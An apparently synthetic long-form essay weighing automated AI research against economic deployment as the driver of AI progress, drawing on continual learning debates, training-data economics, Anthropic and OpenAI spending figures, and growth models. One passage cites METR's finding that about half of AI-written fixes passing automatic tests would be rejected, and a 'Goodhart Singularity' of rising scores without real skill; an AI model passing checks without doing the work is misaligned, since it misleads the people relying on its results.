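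He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, replied that they seriously disagreed only about the second date. He gave continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. In the year AI starts to code better than any person, he argued, research on algorithms will speed up enough that a discovery that now seems likely in 2032 will come before the year ends. In *AI 2027*, developers first make do with extra training on recent data, including data from real jobs, every week and then every day, before better methods arrive. So even the scenario most identified with automated research uses data from deployment, though research produces the breakthrough.

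Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Patel gave up on existing tools too early. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* he points out that if a few corrected paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel could collect such examples and supply them at the start of every session. A company could also retrain a specialised model periodically. Businesses spend years training some employees, but few have put comparable effort into an AI. Mowshowitz would bet on earlier dates than both of Patel's. He also expects today's models to transform the economy even without continual learning, because firms would redesign work around what AI can do.

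Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that reinforcement learning could work much like human learning, in which people notice that something went well or badly and adjust. AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he thinks these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning on the job. He also estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, while developers would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, over 3,000 times as many. A method that learned as much as a person from the same amount of computation would therefore produce vastly superhuman AI almost at once.

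Patel (2025) answered in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn were very unlikely to solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century. He added that AI companies were paying suppliers to teach models web browsing and financial modelling in Excel, which would be pointless if the companies expected models to pick up such skills at work. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that the companies may want products they can sell soon. The objection seems right, since a company that expected continual learning within three years would still need revenue until then.

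The experts Patel cites were divided too. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him, while Dario Amodei was more hopeful. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as a future development.

### Reed's argument against the isolated data centre

If Kokotajlo is right, automated researchers could invent continual learning before AI has spread through the economy. Reed doubts that they could do it in isolation. He warns readers that he makes "bombastic claims" and that one step is partly a guess, but he sets out his reasoning clearly:

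1. It is impossible to get good at most things without practice.
2. AI companies lack the data that their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example can't fix this, because in most cases the relevant data do not exist.
4. Simulations and synthetic data, which AI itself generates, can't fix it either.
5. So the data for superintelligence in most fields outside coding will become available only through deploying AI throughout the economy.

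Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible, but not that a closed data centre could quickly produce it.

He points to AI's uneven abilities as evidence that it needs to practise. A model that can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam can't work as a lawyer, and may lose at noughts and crosses. Companies now improve models one skill at a time. He cites Mechanize's description of an engineer spending a week building a training environment that corrects a single failure in a leading model.

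Another reader of Patel's essay suggested that practice in enough varied environments might teach a model how to learn, so that it would pick up later skills faster. Developers could test whether models trained in more environments learn unfamiliar tasks sooner. The suggestion remains uncertain because the evidence on whether skills carry over between fields is mixed. Automated engineers could also do Mechanize's work, and a million of them could correct a million failures in the same week. But someone has to notice the failures first, and often that is a person using the model for real work.

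### Missing records of work

Reed thinks coding has progressed so fast because a program's text is the work itself, and programmers have published huge amounts of it. For most other jobs, the internet holds descriptions of the work, commentary and advice. He compares training on these to teaching AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, with chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, bringing AI to its current level at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

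Companies can pay people to create the missing records. They hire doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers, and they build near-perfect copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb for models to practise on. OpenAI reportedly expects AI to train on recordings of how professionals in all fields do their daily work. Reed accepts that a company could build factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, but argues that this would be slow and expensive, and that the company's progress would still depend on the real economy.

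His own guess implies that paid records of work would cost $500 billion for a single field, at $50 an hour for 10 billion hours. Paid records can replace learning from use only if models need far fewer hours.

A company can also learn from its own operations. Reed makes an exception for some marketing, communications and legal work, where Anthropic benefits from being its own customer.

### Learning more from less

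Reed says that even a thousandfold improvement in learning efficiency doesn't help a model that has no relevant data. That is true, but having none is an extreme case. A model trained on negotiation textbooks and accounts of past negotiations might need only a few real ones to become good at it. A company could develop a model's general ability to learn before deploying it, and that ability would then provide much of the skill that Reed expects from long deployment. The model would still need to work in real jobs, but for weeks instead of years.

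Reed answers that researchers need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one, and notes that evolution had such a set. This claim seems too strong for skills that unfamiliar games can test, but those tests may not show which method would learn best from a client's hints or a customer's silence.

Greenblatt thinks developers can make up for poor learning efficiency by using a lot of computing power to extract more from scarce feedback, and by training on far more examples than any person sees, which is worthwhile because every copy can use what one copy learns.

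### Algorithms or data?

Reed also doubts that the industry has a good record of learning more from the same data. He cites Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which argues that forecasters label any improvement not explained by computing power as algorithmic progress, though much of it came from better data. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese open model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same design and training set-up. He attributes the difference almost entirely to larger datasets aimed at the skills that people test.

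Millidge noted that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply expert-written data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly, as far as he could tell, from the big AI companies. He thought it plausible that this spending was growing three- to fourfold a year. He called his evidence "theoretically just vibes" and proposed training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same computing power.

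In September 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast site published an experiment comparing the gains from newer training data with the gains from newer model recipes. The researchers chose a published recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the computing power needed to reach the same score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

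The researchers report that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, because their effects on benchmark scores are nearly additive. But the gains overlap a good deal when measured in computing power. Using the newest data and the newest recipe together raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas independent gains would multiply to 44-fold.

The result may not hold for leading models. The experiment's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ calculations, a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁷ that Greenblatt expected. The researchers suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which can also learn from lower-quality text. Many recipe improvements make large training runs possible, and a small experiment does not measure their value. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains of the past two years.

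The finding supports Millidge more than it supports Reed. The newer collections were better largely because their makers gathered and filtered web pages more skilfully, which didn't require any customer to use a model. Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could run the same kind of tests, training models on different selections of text and keeping whatever worked. But the web is finite, and filtering can't keep improving for ever.

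Data also affect the case for a software feedback loop. Estimates of r, the returns to research effort, count better data as software progress, which is why Epoch AI calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. Measured in doublings, data supplied about two-thirds of the separate gains in the experiment. If two-thirds of past software progress depended on data that automated researchers could not keep improving, an r of 1.4 would fall to about 0.5, and the loop would fade. If automated researchers could improve the data, r would not change.

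Outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth at the leading companies. According to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), no public source links each company's training data to its models' performance and its revenue. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies publish their spending on data, or that researchers estimate it from suppliers such as Surge and Scale.

### Practice in simulation

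Reed argues that simulated practice won't be enough, partly because automated researchers can't tell whether a model is improving at a skill without access to the real work. He cites METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass automatic tests. An isolated AI might raise its scores without getting better at the work, which he calls a "Goodhart Singularity", after the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

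Reed's other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Millions of people reveal what they want by what they buy, and nobody has that information before a product goes on sale, so no simulation can contain it. Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a strategy board game that lasts about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but by about the fifth minute his plans no longer predict anything.

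AI can learn some skills without being used in the real economy. AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without commentary or human games, because a program can apply the rules and tell who won. Much ordinary work has parts that can be checked in a similar way. Mowshowitz breaks tax preparation into short tasks, such as finding the right menu or filling in a box, and most of them are common and easy to check. An AI could practise these millions of times without a customer.

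Practice against oneself works less well when success depends on other people. An AI that played Twilight Imperium only against its own copies might learn to beat them and then lose to Reed's friends. Cursor found users hard to simulate but got a highly ranked model largely from simulated practice, so its experience is consistent with both sides. Hayek's point seems stronger for choosing a new product than for auditing accounts, where the standards exist before the work starts.

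### How many copies are enough?

Even if AI needs to learn from real work, it may not need much of it. Patel expects the gains from deployment to shrink as the number of copies grows. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed.

Rare events are the main reason to want more copies. Suppose a problem comes up once in every million days of work. A thousand copies would take nearly three years to meet it once, while a million copies would meet it about once a day. Missing it could matter in medicine or aviation, though it may not in consulting. A reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site thinks that research and physical jobs have so many rare problems that even the billionth copy would learn something valuable.

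If a thousand copies per occupation were enough, covering the roughly 1,000 occupations in the American survey that Erdil and Barnett used would take a million AI workers. Chan and colleagues' method implies that one company could already run about 20 million AI researchers, so it would have enough computing power. It would still need employers willing to take the AI workers, and time to see results. The public might hardly notice a pilot of that size, but it could meet the requirement in Reed's argument long before AI did most of the economy's work.

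Reed gives a partial answer in a footnote, where he credits Herbie Bradley, another writer on AI, with the idea that the economy's tasks change in response to AI. For example, once AI writes most contracts, lawyers may spend their time on new kinds of dispute, and records from before the change would be a poor guide to them. A single pilot would not be enough then, and AI would have to continue working in the economy to keep up.

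### Data as a by-product of output

Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia model learning from use across a whole economy in *Data-Driven Automation*. In their model, doing any task produces data that make machines more productive at it. People do the tasks they can still do more cheaply than machines.

When data from one task are no help with any other, two numbers determine whether machines eventually do everything. One is σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The other is η, the percentage by which a machine's productivity rises when it has 1 per cent more data. Let η be 0.5, and suppose machines do both bookkeeping and design but have four times as much data on bookkeeping:

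1. Machines are 4^0.5, or 2, times as productive at bookkeeping, so it costs half as much.
2. The economy uses 2^σ times as much bookkeeping as design.
3. If σ is 1, that is twice as much. Bookkeeping produces new data only twice as fast, so its fourfold lead shrinks.
4. If σ is 3, that is eight times as much, and the lead grows.

The outcome depends on whether σ exceeds 1/η, which is 2 here. If σ is 2 or less, tasks with little data catch up and machines eventually do almost everything. If σ is greater than 2, data can keep accumulating in tasks that already have plenty, and people keep some of the work permanently.

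The result changes if data from one task help with others. If a chain of such links connects every pair of tasks, automation spreads to the whole economy whatever σ and η are. But it may spread unevenly, because data from a closely linked group of tasks can keep improving AI at those tasks for a long time while helping little with others. Programming may be such a group today, in which case AI could do most software work for years before it learned much about nursing or sales.

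The last stage is always slow if the stock of machines is fixed. People's share of tasks falls as a power of time, not by a constant percentage each year. For example, if the share fell in inverse proportion to time and was 10 per cent in year 10, it would still be 1 per cent in year 100. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people would do them more cheaply.

Firms also choose where to use AI without considering how their data would help the rest of the economy. In the model, when tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a government could speed up automation by steering machines towards tasks with little data.

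The model assumes that data never lose their value, which is too optimistic if Bradley is right that tasks keep changing. *A Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2026) lets data go out of date, and an earlier version, *A Growth Model of the Data Economy* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019), has diminishing returns in the long run. *Data-Driven Automation* also treats data, not scientists, as the scarce input to AI. It shows how deployment could drive automation without any research, but it can't show whether deployment or research would contribute more.

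### Competition for users

Farboodi and Veldkamp explain that apps are often free because companies also get valuable data about their customers. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel predicts that AI companies will similarly offer discounts to firms that let models train on their work, especially difficult and valuable work, and may withhold the best models from firms that refuse.

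He expects three further effects on competition:

- The company with the best model would attract the most demanding work, which would improve its model further, so a lead would be worth more.
- Companies would release their best models sooner. Anthropic used Mythos internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June, and with continual learning those four months would have cost it four months of lessons from customers.
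- Customers would find it hard to leave. Switching to another company's AI would be like dismissing an employee who had spent months getting to know the business, so developers could charge more.

The pressure to release early matters to the wider dispute because, in the research-centred scenario, a company keeps its best system to itself while the system improves. If systems learned mainly from customers, that secrecy would slow their improvement.

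Patel also predicts that AI systems will become more varied as they gather different experience, and that regulators and safety researchers will have to deal with models that change every day. Large firms would probably get personalised models first, because many employees could share one. He estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it handles more than 2,400 requests at once, so a private version for one person might need over 100 times as much computing power per request.

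The prediction about a growing lead is in tension with his December essay, in which he expected no runaway advantage for the first company to make progress on continual learning. He argued that rivals would soon copy the method, and that earlier advantages of this kind, such as having more chatbot users, had done little to reduce competition. Both positions can be right if rivals can copy a learning method but not the customer records used with it. Even then, if the gains from adding copies fall steeply after the first thousand in each job, a rival with far fewer customers could soon learn nearly as much.

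## What adoption, revenue and laboratory spending show

Firms decide how much AI to buy, and AI companies decide how to split their computing power between serving those firms and doing research. Both decisions are evidence of where people with money at stake expect the value to be.

### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The result depends on the wording. About half as many firms said yes to an earlier version that asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. The survey also counts a plumber who drafts emails with a chatbot the same as a bank that has rebuilt its back office around AI.

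*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and co-authors, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their firms used AI, probably in part because the sample leans more towards large firms than the Census does. More than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent in total over the next three years, about a quarter of the normal American rate of growth. These are guesses by managers, few of whom can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed, and were made before most of 2026's AI agents existed.

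*The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey relies on managers' accounts of their own firms, and managers who have just bought AI agents have a reason to report progress, so the flat profit figure is more believable than the rise in use.

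Both sides of the dispute would have predicted small effects by 2026, since neither expected AI to transform ordinary firms so soon.

### More code than software

AI has spread furthest in programming, so that occupation gives the best early test of whether more activity means more output. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

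Suppose writing code takes 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. The other work, including deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what users complain about, takes as long as before. The whole job takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so a team can release 1.3 times as much in the same period.

Releases are an imperfect measure of output. A release may contain a new product or just a corrected spelling mistake, and much of the software firms write for their own use is never released. Downloads may also take time to respond. Still, the result supports the deployment-centred view's claim that the tasks AI can't do limit the gains from those it can.

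### What customers pay

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence on revenue, because the company had to publish them to sell shares. It added results for the third quarter of 2026 on 2 November. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that these results are unaudited. The table combines Rijo's figures with those of Sacra, which analyses private companies. The first-quarter figures are calculated by subtraction.

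| Anthropic in 2026, $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Spending on computing | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

Third-quarter revenue was 12 times as high as a year earlier, at an annual rate of about $68 billion. Quarterly growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. The loss came mainly from $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and from $2 billion of charges for matching donations.

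Figures for OpenAI are less reliable. In mid-August 2026, press reports put its annual recurring revenue at just over $40 billion. At the end of September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put it close to $70 billion. Growth of some 70 per cent in under seven weeks seems too fast, so the two figures may measure different things. If the later figure is right, the two companies are about the same size.

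Anthropic has grown mostly because its existing customers are using more. On 30 September it had over 11,900 customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the past year, compared with about 950 a year before, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning existing customers were spending nine times as much as a year earlier. Total revenue over the past 12 months had grown 13-fold. If Anthropic measures both over the same period, about 70 per cent of its revenue came from firms that were already customers. The Census would record no change for these firms, because they would have reported using AI in both years, so surveys that count users probably understate how fast AI is spreading through the economy.

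Revenue can overstate the value of AI too. According to *Anthropic's IPO* in Daily Sabah, most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token. If an agent needs twice as many tokens to produce the same program, Anthropic earns twice as much and the customer gains nothing. Revenue can also understate AI's value, because it leaves out whatever customers gain beyond the price, and AI prices are falling. Anthropic says one model released in September cost customers about 40 per cent less per task than the model before it.

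### How much of it is software work?

Nobody outside the companies can say exactly how their revenue divides between uses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that much of the growth comes from businesses using Claude to write software and do office work, but does not give the share of each. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, describes reliance on corporate coding as a risk because revenue could narrow if coding demand levels off before Anthropic finds other business. Software is therefore probably the largest single use of Claude.

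Other figures don't settle the question. The share of large customers that use both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its applications rose from around 30 per cent at the end of 2025 to more than 50 per cent. Those applications include Claude Code as well as office tools, so a platform customer could join this group by adding a coding tool. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five unnamed customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That averages about $1.7 billion each. If some of them build Claude into products that they sell to others, even Anthropic may not know what work the final users are doing.

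Both sides can cite software revenue as evidence, as Barnett and Leong's exchange over Mechanize showed. Barnett treats it as revenue from ordinary white-collar work, which is the better reading when measuring current value, because most of the programs customers buy have nothing to do with building AI.

Revenue is also biased towards the deployment-centred view. When Anthropic's engineers use Claude to improve the next Claude, no customer pays, and the work appears in the accounts only as a cost. Revenue therefore doesn't directly measure the activity that matters most to the research-centred view.

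Anthropic's IPO filing is consistent with either view. According to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, the company estimates that knowledge workers produced more than $40 trillion of economic value in 2025, and it is targeting finance, health care and manufacturing as well as software. Its current revenue is less than 0.2 per cent of that sum. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the same filing that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves itself, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

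### What AI companies use research computing for

Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI used its computing power in 2024, starting from documents that the company had shown investors:

1. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on running models for users.
2. It also recorded $1 billion for research, as one year's part of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion.
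3. Training and research together therefore cost about $5 billion.
4. The final training runs of the models that OpenAI released cost about $500 million, or roughly 10 per cent of that.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of step 4. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 65,000 chips for 125 days at $2, the cost is about $390 million. The low end of each range gives a cost of $130 million and the high end gives $1.2 billion, so the 10 per cent figure could be much higher or lower. The investors' documents date from September 2024 and include a forecast for the last three months of that year.

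Two Chinese companies later provided a check by publishing their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the size of the models it had released.

| Company | Research computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
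| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest of the spending paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model whose cost is very uncertain. Experiments leave chips idle more often than large training runs do, so final runs probably did a larger share of the actual calculations than their share of spending.

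Companies spend several times as much on experiments as on training the models they sell, which supports Erdil and Barnett on one point, that better AI takes more than ideas. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

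By 2026 research computing also included a growing amount of AI labour. The share of OpenAI's research computing used to run its own coding models rose 100-fold in six months. It must have started at 1 per cent or less, because a share can't exceed 100 per cent. The 100-fold figure alone doesn't show how large the share became, since it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

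A small share would be compatible with the research-centred view. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a leading company that automates its research but uses only 5 to 10 per cent of its computing power to run the AI researchers, compared with 35 per cent for their experiments and 20 per cent for generating training data. OpenAI's sudden increase is therefore better evidence that its staff find the agents useful than that the company has begun the kind of loop *AI 2027* describes.

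### Research or customers

Companies also have to divide their computing power between research and customers. The table gives the newest estimates. OpenAI's total for 2025 is derived from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which reports that the company had committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The Anthropic figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimated some of them.

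| | Total spending on computing | Research, training and internal use | Paying customers | Free users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26%, including free users | |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about half | about half, including free users | |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at least 51% | 44% | up to 5% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | at least 66% | 27% | up to 7% |

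OpenAI's spending shifted toward users, while Anthropic's shifted toward research and internal use. OpenAI's spending on research grew from $5 billion to perhaps $8 billion in 2025, while its spending on users grew more than fourfold. Anthropic's spending on research and internal use grew about fivefold in a year, but its spending on paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, even though its revenue rose 14-fold. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's 2024 figure leaves out the computing that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models in its own products, and Anthropic treats its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. Internal use also includes any office work that Claude does for Anthropic's staff.

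Anthropic gave up a good deal of immediate income for research, even though it was short of computing power and had customers waiting. Each dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026 brought in $6.80 of revenue. At that rate, moving a tenth of its research computing to customers would have brought in another $4 billion, raising revenue by a quarter. The true gain would have been smaller, since the next customers might have paid less and resellers take part of the price.

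### Beliefs and value

Anthropic's choice shows that its managers expect research to be profitable, but not that they are right or that the benefits to society will come from research.

Laboratories' spending on research does not by itself support the research-centred view, partly because today's research mostly aims at models that do ordinary work better. A drug company may spend more on developing a pill than on manufacturing it, but patients still benefit only by taking it. Similarly, if Anthropic uses two-thirds of its computing power to make Claude a better accountant, that fits the deployment-centred view. The spending would support the research-centred view only if it went on AI that improves AI, and the published accounts do not separate that from other research.

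Competition can also make research worth more to a company than to everyone else. Suppose two AI companies evenly split a market of $100 billion a year, and each spends $30 billion a year on research. If either stopped, its customers would soon move to the other's better model, so each has good reason to keep spending to protect its $50 billion. Together they would spend $60 billion a year even if the improvements were worth only $20 billion a year to customers. Anthropic described this kind of pressure when it warned that it must close the loop or lose to rivals.

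Spending can also understate the value of research because, as Denain and Wu point out, rivals can often copy a company's findings at a fraction of the cost.

It would help if companies published how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI agents, as Cunningham and colleagues ask.

### What finances the next chips

Cunningham and colleagues point out that revenue can pay for data as well as chips, so the economic feedback loop could relieve two of the shortages that might stop a software loop. At the leading companies, however, chip orders have far exceeded revenue, and investors are covering the difference because they expect future returns.

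Anthropic earned about $21 billion in total from the start of 2023 to June 2026. By then it had raised $141 billion from investors and, as Mowshowitz points out, still held $131 billion. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, so customers were paying for the computing that Anthropic was already using.

Investors' money helps Anthropic order and pay for computing. By 10 November the company had signed commitments worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. A year's revenue at the third-quarter rate would not quite cover that amount, even before salaries and other costs. Suppliers have more reason to sign such contracts with a customer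 that has over $100 billion in the bank and can raise more. The share sale and a private placement that Anthropic announced on 10 November were to raise about $84.6 billion, enough for more than a year of those payments.

The price of the shares depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. At the top of its range, Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion, or 15 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. If investors eventually pay 25 times annual profit for a mature company, and Anthropic keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would need profits of $41 billion and revenue of about $204 billion, three times the present rate, to justify the price at which it sold the shares. Either widespread use of AI in offices or the automation of Anthropic's own research could produce that revenue, so the share price does not show which one buyers expect.

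Expectations can change faster than revenue. Anthropic's valuation of $1.02 trillion is only slightly above May's $965 billion and about half the $2 trillion that the press had reported before the sale. Some of the investors are also suppliers. Google has promised to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, which has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, so a loss of confidence could cut both Anthropic's funding and Google's sales. Anthropic can cancel a deal with SpaceXAI worth up to $120.5 billion at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but most of its other large contracts bind it for years.

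Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic concluded that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to stop leading companies from buying more computing power. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow quickly for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, but that growth after that would require an economic transformation. If OpenAI's spending on computing kept tripling each year from $50 billion in 2026, it would reach $450 billion in 2028 and $1.35 trillion in 2029, more than 1 per cent of the world's output. Investors could hardly provide that much every year on expectations alone, so by then customers would have to pay for most of it.

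## Growth models that contain both channels

If AI companies keep tripling their spending on computing each year, the economy will have to grow very fast for customers to pay for it. Economists have built models to study whether AI could cause such fast growth. Several include both automated research and automated ordinary work, so economists can compare the two within one hypothetical economy. They can't do this with growth accounting, which only divides up growth that has already happened.

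### Machines that build machines

The economic feedback loop has always faded because people can reinvest output in machines but not in more people. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review what economists expect if AI removes that limit. In the simplest case, AI and robots can do any job in production, and

output = A × machines + B × workers

Here A is the number of new machines that one machine could build in a year, and B is what one worker produces. Output can now grow through investment alone. Suppose firms reinvest a quarter of output and 5 per cent of machines wear out each year. If A is 1, the stock of machines grows by 20 per cent a year and doubles in under four years. If A is 2, it grows by 45 per cent a year. If A is only a third, roughly what capital yields in a rich country today, it grows by about 3 per cent a year, hardly faster than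 now. Rapid growth therefore requires machines that are cheap relative to what they produce, as well as able to replace people.

Trammell and Korinek expect that condition to hold eventually. Once a shortage of workers no longer holds back output, firms gain most from making machines more productive, so A rises and growth accelerates. Rising wages also make this more likely, even if robots never improve. Suppose a robot that does one person's job costs $120,000 a year to own and run, and the person earns $60,000. If wages rise by 2 per cent a year, the robot becomes cheaper after about 35 years.

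The usual objection is that nobody can build more land or minerals. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of income and that this share isn't noticeably rising. If resources keep a fixed share, then in the long run

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ (1 − capital's share of income)

If technology improves by 1 per cent a year and capital earns a third of income, output grows by 1.5 per cent a year. If machines do all the work and resources earn 5 per cent of income, the same improvement in technology makes output grow by 20 per cent a year. If resources were harder to replace than this calculation assumes, their share of income would rise and growth would slow.

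The formula also qualifies the view that growth will come mainly from deployment. Without technological progress, it gives no long-run growth, because ever more machines would share the same land. Automating ordinary production work multiplies the growth from research by about thirteen.

Growth can rise without full automation. If machines could build machines but people still had to work in shops and care homes, the stock of machines could grow by 30 per cent a year. Consumption would then grow by about 10 per cent a year if machines accounted for a third of the value of consumer goods and services. This result requires the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in consumer industries to be exactly 1. If it were lower, the shortage of workers would eventually hold consumption back.

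No economy has yet shown signs of either pattern. In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus looked for faster growth, a surge in computing's share of capital and easier replacement of workers by machines, and found none. One of the two reviewers has extended Nordhaus's tests to 2025 and got the same result.

### Research without the rest

Suppose instead that AI does all the research but people still do the ordinary work. Better technology raises output, which pays for more chips to run more AI researchers, but new ideas also become harder to find. Let n be the yearly growth of the population, and r the returns to research effort. In Trammell and Korinek's version of the standard model, output per person grows in the long run at

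- n × r if people do the research;
- n × r ÷ (1 − r) if machines do it and r is below 1.

If n is 1 per cent and r is a third, the average Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy, automating research raises long-run growth from 0.33 to 0.5 per cent a year. With the same n and an r of 0.9, growth after automation would be 9 per cent a year, and if r is 1 or more, growth accelerates without limit. The case for automated research as the main source of growth therefore depends on the fields in which r is high.

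Trammell and Korinek give two reasons to expect a higher r from AI researchers than from people. Firms can put extra computing power into one larger system, but they can't combine several people's brains into one. AI companies can also copy their best model, while human research has had to draw on less able people as it expanded. Another study, which removes the effect of this fall in average ability, estimates r at three-fifths, which would give long-run growth of 1.5 per cent in the example.

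Even with a low r, growth would be rapid while the research workforce expanded. If AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling every ten months, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64.

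Some models of innovation give a more pessimistic answer because faster research can make each result less profitable, whatever the supply of ideas. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from the result until a rival does better. Suppose an improvement costs $10 million to develop and earns $5 million a year. The firm makes a profit if it stays ahead for more than two years, but loses $7.5 million if automated rivals overtake it in six months. Firms would then slow their research to a pace that was still profitable. The strength of this argument is uncertain, because automation would also make the improvement cheaper to develop. If its cost fell to $1 million, a six-month lead would be enough. AI companies have so far responded to shorter leads by spending more.

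Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would robustly bring much faster growth, while automating research might not do so on its own. This supports the deployment-centred view of how large the effect would be, but not of what would happen first. They also think automated researchers could soon invent the machines that automate production, in which case research would trigger the transformation but most of the effect would come from automating ordinary work.

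### How much of each is enough

AI will probably take over part of both kinds of work before it takes over all of either. Trammell and Korinek give a condition for growth to accelerate in that case. If workers earn two-thirds of income and the elasticity of substitution is 1 everywhere, it simplifies to

r × share of research automated > ⅔ × share of ordinary work not yet automated

The table applies the condition to several values of r.

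| Returns to research effort (r) | Share of tasks AI must do if it automates both kinds of work equally | Share of ordinary work AI must do if it already does all research |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓ (whole economy) | 67% | 50% |
| ⅗ (whole economy, adjusted for ability) | 53% | 10% |
| 1 | 40% | none |
| 5 (computer chips) | 12% | none |

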